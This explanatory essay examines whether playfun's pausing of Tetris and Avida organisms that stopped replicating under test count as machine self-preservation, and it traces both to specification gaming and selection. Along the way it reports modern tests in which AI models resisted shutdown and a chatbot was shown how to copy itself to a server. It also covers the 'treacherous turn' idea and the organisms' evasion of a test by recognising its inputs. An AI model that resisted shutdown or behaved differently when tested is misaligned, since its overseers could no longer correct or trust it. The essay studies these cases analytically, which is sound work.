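# The paused Tetris game and the Avida organisms that "played dead": are they evidence of machine self-preservation?

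## The two stories and the question they raise

The paused Tetris game and the Avida organisms that "played dead" are two anecdotes from computer science that predate today's chatbots. In the first, a program that played Nintendo games paused Tetris just before it would have lost, and never resumed. In the second, small self-copying programs evolved to stop copying themselves when an experimenter tested them, and so escaped deletion. People cite both as early signs that machines resist being ended. Whether they are depends on how each system worked, and the two systems had very little in common.

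The Tetris story comes from Tom Murphy VII, a computer scientist who wrote a pair of programs to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. Murphy (2013) presented them in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke research, on 1 April, with a disclaimer that the work was "100% real". One of the programs, Playfun, presses the buttons. In Tetris, the player packs falling blocks into complete rows, which then vanish. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) defines the game as over when there is no space for the next block at the top of the grid. Murphy judged Playfun's placement of the blocks "worse than random", and it completed no rows. With the stack near the top, Playfun paused the game right before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused. Murphy called this the only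 clever thing it did in Tetris.

The Avida story comes from Charles Ofria. Avida is a software system at Michigan State University in which short computer programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete. To study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations, Ofria wanted to stop a population from getting any faster at copying itself. He had the system test each new mutant in isolation and eliminate it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to climb again. Ofria told Zimmer (2005), in the magazine *Discover*, that the organisms had evolved a way to tell the test from their usual environment by the numbers he fed them: "If it was a test environment, they said, 'Let's play dead.'" *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes with Ofria among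 its many co-authors, gives a fuller account. In that version the organisms stop replicating during the test, whereas in Zimmer's they stop processing numbers.

### Two readings of the same behaviour

Both men used the language of life and death. Murphy captioned his last Tetris screenshot "Death is imminent", and Ofria told Zimmer about a thing "coming to kill them". Such language makes it easy to claim that machines were avoiding their own end long before chatbots did.

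In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) applied the term "treacherous turn" to the Avida organisms. He took the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for an AI that behaves well while people can still stop it and shows its real aims once they cannot. Some people had told Muehlhauser that they thought this unrealistic even for a machine far more capable than any then in existence. He answered that it had already happened at least once, twenty years earlier, in the research that Ofria and his co-authors published in 2001. His point is about concealment under test, but concealment saved the organisms from deletion, so the story is also told as one about survival.

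If the Tetris and Avida cases are evidence of machine self-preservation, a common account of its history is wrong. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), resistance to shutdown was a purely theoretical worry until Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research tested modern AI agents. The Tetris pause happened more than a decade before those tests, and the Avida case was earlier still.

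People describe the newer cases in much the same words. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) recounts a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy around the world at all costs, then showed it a company email. According to the email, the company had dropped that goal and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When the magazine's reporter asked him whether the model had a survival instinct, he replied with an argument about subgoals that is old in AI safety. Its conclusion, called instrumental self-preservation, is that a system keeps itself running because this helps it reach some other goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) repeats the computer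 scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

The rival reading, which leaves survival out, is that someone chose a measure of success that failed to capture what they wanted, and the system did well by that measure anyway. This is usually called specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, 2020) defines as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Readers of Murphy's paper took this view within weeks. In *NES-game playing AI* (2013), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter described the frozen Tetris game as the sort of thing nobody expects "when we wrote that utility function" (here, a measure of how good an outcome is). Lehman and colleagues sorted their anecdotes into four groups and put Ofria's under "misspecified fitness functions", next to one about a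 program that "repaired" a faulty sorting routine by making it always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

The two readings could both be true, since a system could exploit a bad measure by keeping itself going if the measure rewards that. They differ over whether the system's own continuation plays any part in producing the behaviour, as a means to something, or whether an observer reads that role in afterwards.

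Researchers now ask the same question about current models. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, examined a test in which models had resisted shutdown. The team traced the behaviour of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to a misguided attempt to finish what it treated as its main task. The resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that complying with shutdown came first. A wider review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found only two studies of self-preservation to assess and concluded that they do not yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns set off by the design of the scenarios. The old cases are appealing because they are small and their makers could see how they worked.

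### Search, learning and evolution

An objective function is the numerical measure by which a program ranks outcomes. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a program that solves picture CAPTCHAs, the puzzles in which website visitors pick out the tiles that contain some object. The program's objective is to minimise the probability of misjudging a tile. This measure closely matches the program's purpose, but in many tasks the designer settles for something that is easy to count and matches the purpose less well.

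Murphy's companion program, learnfun, inferred a measure for Tetris from a recording of a person playing, so he did not write one by hand. It worked on the assumption that winning means that some number in the console's memory goes up. Strange Loop's *Learnfun and Playfun*, the conference summary of a talk on the work, explains that one program deduces what "winning" is and the other searches for the button presses that "win" the most.

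Playfun literally searched through possible button presses. It ran its games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware on an ordinary computer. An emulator can save the exact state of a game, try some button presses, read off the result, restore the saved state and try others. It is also deterministic, so the same presses from the same state always have the same result. This lets a program compare many continuations before choosing one, much as a chess program looks ahead through possible moves. Murphy called this "time travel". It was slow, taking about an hour of computing on a fast desktop machine to produce some 16 seconds of play.

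Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Benson (2018), in *The Case of the Murderous AI*, explains for lay readers that the computer begins with random actions and, over countless retries, comes to link actions in a given situation with some definition of success, such as winning a game. Video games are a standard exercise. In the usual set-up for the old Atari games, as Lehman and colleagues describe it, the system tries to get the highest possible score by learning a policy, a rule that turns the raw pixels on the screen into an action at each moment. Bad measures can cause problems here too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that beat human players' scores in a boat-racing game by about 20 percent on average, and uses it to warn that designers often fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies"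 for what they want.

The difference affects how to interpret the pause. A reinforcement learner that avoids losing has usually lost many times in training and been changed by those losses. A program that searches with an emulator can avoid losing without ever having lost a game of Tetris, because it can run the game a few seconds ahead, read the resulting numbers, and go back.

Playfun was not trained by reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because it had no policy trained by reward over thousands of games. It did learn by trial and error on a small scale. As it played, it gave more weight to short sequences of button presses that had seemed to bring progress, though Murphy suspected that he could do without this. A commenter in the LessWrong thread also distinguished the program from "normal reinforcement-learning", because it worked out its measure of progress from a person's play,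 whereas normally somebody has to define the reward explicitly.

Avida used evolution rather than either of these methods. Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness. In a computer, a piece of code can replicate by being copied in memory. Variation comes from mutation, a random change to the copy. Differential fitness means that some variants leave more copies than others, and the resulting shift in the population is called selection. None of this requires foresight from the organism or anyone else.

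Selection in a computer commonly takes two forms. An engineer who wants a walking robot can write a fitness function that scores designs by how far they walk, then breed from the best. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a horse breeder choosing the fastest horses. The other form, which Avida uses, sets no target and lets organisms compete for limited resources. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes Avida's organisms as strings of instructions drawn from a set of 26, which compete for memory space and the processor time they need to copy themselves. Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, told Zimmer that the system "is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it".

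Avida had a reward, but the word can mislead. The physicist Chris Adami, Ofria's former adviser, fed numbers to the organisms and sped up the reproduction of any that could process them, for example by adding two together. The extra speed didn't change how an individual organism behaved. Each organism ran the code it was born with, and code that reproduced faster had more copies in later generations. When people write that the organisms "learned" to spot the test, they are describing a change over many generations in which programs remained.

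Ofria's test added his own rule to this open competition. The organisms had no objective function to game, at least not in the sense that playfun did. Ofria used replication speed under one fixed set of inputs as a proxy for replication speed in general, which may have been a badly chosen measure.

### Game over and shutdown

Both stories are about an ending, which can mean either game over or shutdown. Game over ends a game or training episode, but the program playing it keeps running. Shutdown stops or deletes the acting system itself.

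Murphy's paper contains a plain example of a game over. He left playfun playing *Super Mario Bros.* while he was away on a trip, and it spent about a thousand hours of processor time getting Mario to an awkward ledge in the second level. Mario collected the coins there and died when the clock ran out. After he lost all his lives, the game started over and playfun brought him back to the same ledge. Mario died repeatedly during those thousand hours without any harm to playfun.

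Benson describes a learning program, built by a researcher named Branavan, that could press the Shutdown button of the computer it ran on. A program can learn from losing a game because it is still running afterwards and can record the loss. Pressing Shutdown stopped this program before it could record anything, so it could not learn through practice to avoid the button.

Writers do not always distinguish avoiding a game over from resisting shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites a study of game-playing agents trained to seek out the unfamiliar as some experimental support for the idea that advanced AI may resist being shut down. The agents avoided dying even where death merely returned them to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar. Recent tests of language models come closer to shutdown resistance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering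 of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism in their environment while trying to complete an unfinished task.

In the Tetris story, the game was about to end. Playfun kept running while the game was paused, and it would have kept pressing buttons after a game over, as it did after Mario lost his last life. In Ofria's experiment, the program being tested was an individual organism, and it faced deletion while the rest of the population and the Avida software kept running.

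## How the Tetris program worked and why it paused

The program learnfun inferred a measure of progress, and playfun searched for button presses that would raise it. Neither contained any of the rules of Tetris or any instruction to avoid losing or to pause, so the pause has to be explained by how the measure and the search interacted.

Readers can work out much of that because Murphy released the source code, and his paper prints the main loops and lists most of the settings.

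### What learnfun took from the recording

The Nintendo console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. With so little room, games of the period usually kept each important value in a fixed place. In *Super Mario Bros.*, one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world, and another the level within that world. Learnfun reads only these bytes, frame by frame at 60 frames a second, and ignores the picture and sound.

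Learnfun treats a rising number as a sign of winning, but a single byte often doesn't keep rising as the player progresses. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, the first level of world 2 follows the fourth level of world 1, so the world number rises while the level number falls from 4 to 1. Murphy therefore used lexicographic orderings, which compare several bytes in a fixed order of importance, as a dictionary compares words letter by letter.

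An ordered list L of memory locations determines how two snapshots of the memory, A and B, are ordered. If A holds the smaller byte at the first location on the list where they differ, then A comes before B, written A <_L B, regardless of the bytes at later locations. If A and B agree at every location on the list, they count as equal.

Suppose a recording contains four snapshots in which the bytes for world and level are (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 1) and (2, 2). Under the ordering ⟨world, level⟩, each snapshot is greater than the one before. The third counts as greater even though its level byte drops, because the ordering compares the world byte first, and that rises from 1 to 2. Under ⟨level, world⟩, the same step would count as a fall. The method also works for numbers too big for one byte. When a two-byte counter goes from ⟨3, 255⟩ to ⟨4, 0⟩, it has risen by one, and the ordering counts this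 as a rise.

Learnfun builds each list by adding one location at a time, chosen at random from those that pass two tests. With the new location added, the list must never fall from one snapshot to the next, and the new byte must rise at least once while every byte ahead of it on the list stays the same. The list is finished when no location passes. With the four snapshots above, learnfun could begin with the world byte and then add the level byte. It couldn't begin with the level byte, which falls at the third snapshot, and it could never add a byte that stayed at 7 throughout, because that byte never rises. Any byte that passes both tests can join the list, whether it stores a score or a clock.

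One perfect ordering would not be much use, because a player's progress has setbacks. Mario may have to walk left for a moment to get round an obstacle. Learnfun therefore makes many lists from different slices of the recording: 50 from the whole of it, three from each tenth, and more from snapshots spaced evenly through it, such as every hundredth. Each finished list serves as one objective function, and each gets a weight. To find the weight, learnfun collects all the values that the list took during the recording, sorts them, and gives every snapshot a rank between 0 and 1. Then:

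weight = rank of the last snapshot − rank of the first snapshot

If the result is negative, learnfun sets it to 0. An objective that starts near its lowest value and ends near its highest has a weight close to 1, whatever happened in between. Murphy found a mistake in this code while writing the paper. The program had been treating the rank before the first frame as 0, so it gave weight to objectives just for starting high. The corrected version played so much better that he stopped tuning it and spent his remaining computer time trying it on other games. The Tetris result comes from those trials.

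Many games keep a frame counter, a number that goes up by one every frame. It is lowest when the recording starts, highest when it ends, and never decreases, so the formula gives it about as much weight as an objective can get. Murphy's plot of the objectives learned for Tetris is consistent with this. Some of the curves climb smoothly from one end of the recording to the other, and he took these to be frame counters. Others jump at what he believed were the moments when a piece landed, which suggested to him that they included the score.

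Learnfun also saves the player's button presses, cut into pieces of ten frames, or a sixth of a second, which Murphy called motifs. It weights each motif by how often it occurs. Murphy needed motifs because the eight buttons allow 256 combinations on every frame. When he tried a search that picked the best combination one frame at a time, Mario at best twitched on the spot. Motifs limit the search to things a person does, such as holding right for a while, or holding right and jumping.

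A person playing Tetris presses START to get past the title screen, and the same button pauses the game once play has begun. Murphy deduced that START was among the Tetris motifs because playfun spent several seconds at the beginning entering the menu and returning to the title screen.

### How playfun chose the next ten frames

Playfun keeps 40 futures, which are candidate sequences of upcoming button presses. Each is between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly one to thirteen seconds of play. The program makes futures by stringing motifs together. For 35 of them, it favours motifs with high weights. For the other five, it ignores the weights, so even a motif that occurred only once in the recording, as a START press might, has a fair chance of being used.

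At each step, playfun saves the state of the game and cuts the first ten frames off every future to use as candidate moves. If some of these are identical, it adds random motifs to make up the number. For each candidate, it restores the saved state, plays the move, then runs each of the 40 futures from there to its end and reads the memory. With 40 moves and 40 futures, the program simulates 1,600 continuations before it commits to a sixth of a second of play.

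The memory at the end of each continuation gets a score relative to the memory at the start. In the simplest method that Murphy describes, the program adds up the weights of the objectives that have risen. He gives the full rule in words and leaves the arithmetic to the code, but it can be set out like this. For a move m followed by a future f:

change(m, f) = total weight of the objectives that rose − total weight of those that fell

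Playfun uses these results for two different purposes. To choose a move, it gives each one what Murphy calls an optimistic score:

score of move m = the sum of change(m, f) over the futures where it is positive

To decide which futures to keep, it gives each future a total that includes the bad results:

score of future f = the sum of change(m, f) over all moves, positive or negative

The program therefore never lowers a move's score because some of the futures after it end in disaster. Those futures add nothing to the score, which can't fall below zero. Losing the game has no penalty of its own, and matters only because a future that ends in a loss may add less to the score than one that doesn't.

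Murphy's first version had something closer to a penalty. It ran several random futures from a state and judged the state by the worst result. Mario began jumping cleanly over enemies, but he also stalled in front of medium-sized pits, and Murphy had to add a second set of futures, judged by the best result, to get him moving. Murphy later decided that using the worst result was a mistake in principle. If the program has a good series of button presses available, it never has to carry out a bad one, so it should judge a move by the good continuations.

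After each step, playfun discards the five futures with the lowest totals and replaces seven more with altered copies of the best one. To alter a copy, it cuts off the second half, which it later fills with new motifs. One time in seven, it also swaps every button for its opposite (left for right, up for down, B for A, and Select for Start). Over many steps, the stock fills with sequences that tend to raise the objectives.

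Playfun can only take a loss into account if it shows up in memory before the end of a future. When Mario dies, most of the memory stays the same until the game puts him back at a checkpoint, so Murphy had to make the longest futures longer than that delay for the program to avoid death properly. He disliked this because it built knowledge of the game into a program that was supposed to have none. He thought a recording of a player dying would have helped, but it would have complicated the learning.

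While developing the program, Murphy sometimes found that every future in its stock consisted only of waiting, because the weight of the motif "press no buttons" had grown out of control. He explained that waiting usually improves some objectives a little, since the frame counters and the music cursor (the number that marks the game's place in its background tune) keep advancing. He limited the weights and reserved some futures for random motifs, but neither change affected the counters, so waiting still improved those objectives.

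Playfun also revises its earlier play. Every so often it goes back to a saved state, typically several hundred frames earlier, and tests replacements for all the presses since then, such as random presses or the same presses with some removed. Falls in the objectives do count against a replacement in these tests. Murphy notes in a footnote that where an objective includes a frame counter or the music cursor, a shorter sequence always scores lower than an otherwise equivalent longer one.

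### The Tetris run

Murphy gave learnfun a brief recording of his own play, then ran Tetris with the settings he had tuned for *Super Mario Bros.* He reported only the first run, which does not show how often playfun would have paused.

Murphy suggested that the program stacked pieces badly because a piece earns a few points when it lands. Those points probably counted as progress, so the program had an incentive to put pieces down as quickly as possible instead of fitting them together. Completed rows are worth far more. *Nintendo Tetris AI Revisited* gives the awards in this version as 40, 100, 300 and 1,200 points for one, two, three and four rows at once, multiplied by the level number plus one. But a row is ten squares wide and a piece has four squares, so even one row takes at least three well-placed pieces, and futures made from random motifs would seldom include that. If the program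 used the simplest scoring, the size of the award would not have helped either, because an objective that rises by 1,200 counts the same as one that rises by 1.

As the screen filled, playfun's play began to look slightly more like Tetris. Murphy thought this was probably because some of the futures it simulated now included the end of the game. The improvement came too late to complete a row, and playfun paused the game when the next piece was about to end it.

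Playfun runs until somebody stops it and writes out a recording every once in a while, according to *Learnfun & Playfun* (Tom 7, 2013), the instructions that come with the code (Tom 7 is Murphy's own nickname). Any recording is therefore finite, although people who repeat the story often say the program paused the game "indefinitely" or "forever". Murphy reported that playfun did not unpause Tetris in that run, but his paper does not give the length of the pause.

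### Why a pause could beat playing on

Murphy did not spell out why playfun paused Tetris, but he suggested why it also paused *Bubble Bobble*. Paused states, he wrote, "probably look like modest progress", because memory locations such as the music cursor keep advancing. Applying this explanation to Tetris is an inference with some support. START was among the motifs, and Murphy had spotted what looked like frame counters among the Tetris objectives, but he reported no check of whether those counters keep running while Tetris is paused. Anyone with an emulator could check this by pausing the game and watching the bytes.

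If they do keep running, invented numbers can illustrate the choice. In this example, only two bytes matter, a score of 30 and a clock at 100. Learnfun has found three objectives: ⟨score, clock⟩ with weight 0.5, ⟨score⟩ with weight 0.3, and ⟨clock⟩ with weight 0.2. (Real objectives can be far longer. One that Murphy printed for *Super Mario Bros.* lists 43 locations.) The example also assumes that when the game ends, the score returns to 0 before the future runs out. The table shows the two bytes 60 frames later in three situations.

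| What happens | Score | Clock | ⟨score, clock⟩ | ⟨score⟩ | ⟨clock⟩ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A piece lands with room to spare | 32 | 160 | rises | rises | rises | +1.0 |
| The game stays paused | 30 | 160 | rises | same | rises | +0.7 |
| The last piece lands and the game ends | 0 | 160 | falls | falls | rises | −0.6 |

The paused game does well on ⟨score, clock⟩ because a lexicographic ordering compares the clock when the score is tied. The score byte hasn't changed, and the clock has gone up. While there is room on the screen, landing a piece is still better than pausing, at 1.0 against 0.7, so the program would keep playing until the stack was nearly at the top.

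When the stack is at the top, pressing START can score higher than dropping the last piece. Playfun tests each move with the 40 futures. If it drops the piece, the game is over in every future, so every change is −0.6, and the move scores 0 because negative results add nothing. If it presses START, the game pauses. Suppose ten of the futures contain another START press, which unpauses the game and lets the last piece fall. The other 30 leave the game paused and add 0.7 each, so the move scores 21 and Playfun pauses.

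The exact form of the sum makes little difference. If a rising objective earned credit even in a lost game, dropping the piece would score 40 × 0.2 = 8, and pausing would score 21 + 10 × 0.2 = 23. The assumption about the score byte matters much more. If the old score stayed in memory after the game ended and the clock ran on, these three objectives could not distinguish the lost game from the paused one, and the program would have no basis for preferring either. So if this explanation is right, something in the real game's memory must have made losing score lower than pausing. The slight improvement in play near the end also suggests this, because it too requires the losing futures to have scored lower.

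The same comparison would keep the game paused. Ten frames later, the stack is still at the top and the next piece would still end the game. Pressing START again leads to the bottom row of the table, and pressing nothing leads to the middle row. Playfun keeps generating new futures that contain START, but they end in a lost game, score poorly and drop out of the stock. Going back to revise the recent past wouldn't help much either once the pause has lasted longer than the distance playfun goes back, because the earlier state would also be a paused game.

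In *Bubble Bobble*, playfun paused when the dinosaur was in a tight spot on his last life, but it unpaused after about a thousand frames (around 17 seconds) and killed three monsters in quick succession. According to Murphy, it was using up its futures until a good one came along by chance. Each step of a pause uses up ten frames of every future, and the program discards poor futures and adds new random material while the monsters stand still. A pause also changes the timing, so a jump that would have hit a monster a moment earlier now misses it. Eventually some sequence offers a higher expected gain than the counters, and playfun carries it out.

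The two games probably differed in whether there was an escape to find. A player surrounded by monsters may still have a way out, and a random search can stumble on it. In Tetris, with the next piece about to end the game, there may have been no better sequence of button presses to find, however long the program waited.

Murphy listed START among the problems he still had to solve because it kept showing up in play in annoying ways. He was reluctant to simply ban the button, so he considered letting the program skip a turn instead, which would give it the search time it was getting from the pause. In his instructions for users, he suggests editing the recording so that START appears for a single frame at the very beginning, though he adds that some might consider this cheating. He also acknowledges that pausing sometimes helps, since the program can wait when all its futures are bad, but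 says that if it pauses often, "it probably has no idea what it's doing, anyway."

### How the program treated losing in other games

The same scoring led playfun to sacrifice lives in games where dying barely lowered its score on the objectives. After Murphy fixed the weighting mistake, Mario got through the second level of *Super Mario Bros.* cleanly for the first time, then jumped into the first small pit of the third. Murphy believed this was the best future available. Dying set Mario back only one screen, the objective function didn't include the number of lives, and the other futures probably made little progress because the level was full of difficult jumps.

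Lives go down when a player dies, and learnfun collects only bytes that go up, so it is not surprising that the measure left lives out. The same limitation led to poor play in the fighting game *The Karate Kid*, where the main aim is to reduce the opponent's health. No objective could count a falling number as success, and the automated fighter threw punches and kicks when his opponent was nowhere near.

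In *Bubble Bobble*, playfun wasted its early lives before its long pause. The game revives a dead player very quickly, and Murphy observed that dying looks like a fast way to reach the corner where the player reappears. He noticed the same habit in other games with short delays. Playfun became cautious on its last life, when dying would end the game instead of returning the player to the corner. It still got further than the recording of Murphy's play that it had learned from, which stopped at the start of level 4. Playfun reached level 5, where Murphy ended the run because it was pausing so much and he wanted to try other games before the conference deadline.

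*Pac-Man* has no time limit, and its objective is little more than the score, which rises as the player eats dots while ghosts chase him. Playfun was good at evading the ghosts. It would turn directly towards one in a corridor because the simulation had already shown that the ghost would change direction in time, and it once slipped unharmed into a tiny gap between two of them. Later, Pac-Man drifted so far from the remaining dots that he didn't reach one in any of the futures the program simulated. Murphy wrote that, with no way to raise the score, the program ran him into the ghosts. He died on the first level with 13 dots left.

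## How the Avida organisms came to stop replicating under test

Unlike Playfun, which simulated the results of its moves before pausing Tetris, an Avida organism runs its own code one instruction at a time without simulating anything. If it stops copying itself during a test, mutation and selection have left it with code that stops copying under test conditions. That selection depended on what Avida rewards and which mutants Ofria's test removed.

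### How the organisms compete

Covert's doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010), describes Avida's usual set-up. The organisms live on a grid of cells, and the grid's opposite edges join to form a doughnut shape. Each occupied cell holds one organism and a virtual computer that runs the organism's genome, a list of instructions. Executing each instruction uses one cycle of processor time.

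To reproduce, an organism sets aside memory for an offspring, copies its genome there instruction by instruction, and splits the copy off as a new organism. The copy usually goes into a neighbouring cell and overwrites any organism already there. A slow-copying organism therefore risks being overwritten by another organism's offspring before it finishes its own. The simplest kind of mutation replaces one instruction in the copy with another.

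An experiment normally starts from an ancestor that can only copy itself. Its descendants can come to copy themselves faster in two ways. Their copying code can become more efficient, so that each offspring takes fewer cycles, or they can receive extra cycles for performing logic tasks on binary numbers that Avida supplies. The NOT task, for example, turns every 0 in a number into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. AND takes two numbers and produces a 1 only in the places where both have a 1.

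Avida records an organism's reward as its merit, a number that sets its share of processor time. In the standard environment, NOT doubles an organism's merit and AND multiplies it by 4. The hardest of the nine tasks, EQU, marks the places where two numbers agree and multiplies merit by 32. The total supply of cycles depends only on the number of living organisms, so a larger share for one organism leaves less for the rest. Covert gives the resulting estimate of how fast an organism replicates, which Avida researchers call its fitness:

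fitness = merit ÷ gestation time

Gestation time is the number of cycles an organism needs to produce one offspring. Suppose an organism has a merit of 1 and a gestation time of 400 cycles. A mutation then completes a piece of code that performs NOT, which raises the organism's merit to 2 and its gestation time to 420. The organism now replicates about 1.9 times as fast. A gain of that size spreads quickly through a population, and Ofria wanted to prevent gains of this kind.

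### Why Ofria wanted replication rates to stay level

He was working on how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. Most mutations in Avida are harmful or make no difference. When they are frequent, robustness, the ability of code to keep working after a random change, can matter more than copying speed. Suppose one organism makes ten offspring in the time another makes six. If mutations ruin seven of the faster organism's offspring and two of the slower one's, the faster organism has three working offspring and the slower one has four.

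The 2001 paper that Lehman and colleagues cite for this line of research demonstrated the effect. Its researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower replicator gained the advantage as the mutation rate rose, because its code was more robust to mutations.

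Rewarded tasks make such effects harder to measure. If organisms do better after many generations at a high mutation rate, they may have become more robust, or they may have evolved the ability to perform a new task and received more processor time. Ofria tried to rule out the second explanation by holding replication rates constant, so that he could attribute any remaining improvement to robustness.

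### The first filter and the fixed inputs

According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and ran the mutant in a separate test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and left the rest in the population.

Avida has a standard tool for this sort of measurement, which Covert calls the Test CPU. It is a separate set of virtual hardware, identical to that in the grid, and it can run a newborn organism's genome to work out its merit, gestation time and fitness before the organism joins the others. Researchers had mostly used it to analyse organisms after an experiment, since running every newborn through it slows Avida down considerably. Lehman and colleagues do not name the tool that Ofria used, but their description of his test matches the Test CPU.

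In theory, the filter should have left only mutants that replicated at the old rate, because it removed the faster ones and the slower ones would lose out to their neighbours. Replication rates did stay constant for a while, but then, to Ofria's surprise, they began to rise.

Ofria eventually found that he had been giving every mutant the same input numbers in the test, while inputs in the population varied at random. An organism whose behaviour depended on its inputs could therefore behave differently in the test than in the population. According to Lehman and colleagues, the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating.

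The table shows why they passed the filter. It compares four possible mutants of a parent that performs no tasks. The rates are invented. The parent's rate is set at 1, and the new task is assumed to double the rate.

| Mutant | Rate in the test | Rate in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs no task | 1 | 1 | Stays, with no advantage |
| Performs the task on all inputs | 2 | 2 | The system eliminates it |
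| Performs the task, except on the test inputs | 1 | 2 | Stays and spreads |
| Performs the task, but stops copying on the test inputs | 0 | 2 | Stays and spreads |

Ofria's rule set an upper limit on the measured rate but no lower limit. That was reasonable, because a mutant that really cannot copy itself leaves no offspring and does the experiment no harm. But it meant that an organism with a measured rate of zero passed. If the system had also eliminated every mutant that failed to copy itself in the test, it would have caught the organisms in the bottom row but still missed those in the row above, which look ordinary in the test.

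Neither first-hand account describes the code that recognised the inputs. Any check would have worked if it gave one result on the test numbers and usually gave the other on random ones, so the code didn't need to contain a copy of the test numbers. A mutation could produce such a check by accident, and because the inputs never changed, the check kept working for all the descendants that inherited it. If Ofria had used new numbers each time, a check that happened to fit one set would have been useless on the next.

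The filter may have helped preserve halting after it evolved. This depends on how Ofria measured the parents' replication rates, which Lehman and colleagues do not explain. If he measured them in the same test environment, a parent that halted had a rate of zero. Any of its mutants that no longer halted, and so replicated during the test, would have counted as faster than the parent. The system would then have eliminated those mutants and kept the ones that still halted.

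### Random inputs and part-time tasks

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the population, so they no longer indicated whether an organism was in the test or in the population. This slowed the improvement but did not stop it. Organisms that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time now spread.

A program can do this without its own source of randomness because its inputs are random. It might, for instance, perform a task only when the first number it receives is larger than the second, which would happen about half the time. (Lehman and colleagues do not describe the actual code.) Such an organism behaves the same way in the test and outside it, and it passes if the numbers it receives during the test happen to make it skip the task.

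Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half of the time and so has a 50 percent chance of passing the test. They do not work out whether the gain is worth the risk, but it could be. If the organism replicates twice as fast whenever it performs the task, then after passing the test it replicates at an average of 1.5 times its parent's rate.

Let t be the time since the mutation, counted in the parent's doubling times (one doubling time is how long the parent's line takes to double in number). Then, starting from one organism of each kind:

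average size of an unmutated line = 2^t

average size of the mutant's line = ½ × 2^(1.5t)

The ½ is the mutant's chance of passing the test. At t = 2, after two of the parent's doubling times, the two lines average four organisms each, so the mutant's line has made up for the risk of failing. It is ahead from then on, and at t = 4 it averages 32 organisms against the parent's 16.

The same calculation works for organisms that perform the task more often or less often. The last column gives the average size of the mutant's line after ten doubling times, as a multiple of the unmutated line's size.

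| How often it performs the task | Chance of passing the test | Average rate afterwards | Doubling times to catch up | Relative size after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 51 |
| 100% | 0% | – | Never | 0 |

Only an organism that performs the task every time is certain to fail the test. One that performs it nine times in ten will probably fail, but mutations keep producing many such organisms in a large population, and the few that pass leave enormous numbers of descendants. A lineage faces the test only once, but benefits from the extra speed in every later generation.

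These numbers depend on the assumptions that the task uses no extra cycles, that the test is a single run on fresh random inputs, and that there is always room for more organisms, although a real grid soon fills up. They also depend on the faster and slower spells averaging out to a steady rate of 1.5. If each organism instead spent its whole life at either the normal or the doubled rate, its line would grow about 1.4 times as fast as the parent's and would take roughly two and a half doubling times to catch up.

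The most important assumption is that unmutated offspring do not have to take the test. This fits the published description, in which the system paused for a test when a mutation occurred. But Ofria was interested in high mutation rates, at which many offspring would carry a new mutation and have to be tested. Suppose that every offspring was tested, that the new mutations were otherwise harmless, and that half of the offspring failed. Each act of copying would then turn one organism into an average of 1.5, instead of 2. Even if the line copied itself at 1.5 times the normal rate, it would grow only 1.84-fold in the time that an ordinary line doubled, and would be outcompeted. On these figures, performing the task half the time is an advantage only if fewer than about four in five offspring need testing. Organisms that performed it more rarely would run less risk at each test.

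Testing each mutant several times would have made the filter stricter, but some faster mutants would still have passed. An organism that performs the task half the time has about one chance in a thousand of skipping it in ten tests in a row. One that performs it on one input in a hundred would skip it in all ten about 90 percent of the time and would still be 1 percent faster than its parent, so replication rates would have kept rising, but more slowly.

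### Tracking rates along the lineage

According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each organism's line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues do not explain how far back the comparison went or how much variation Ofria allowed.

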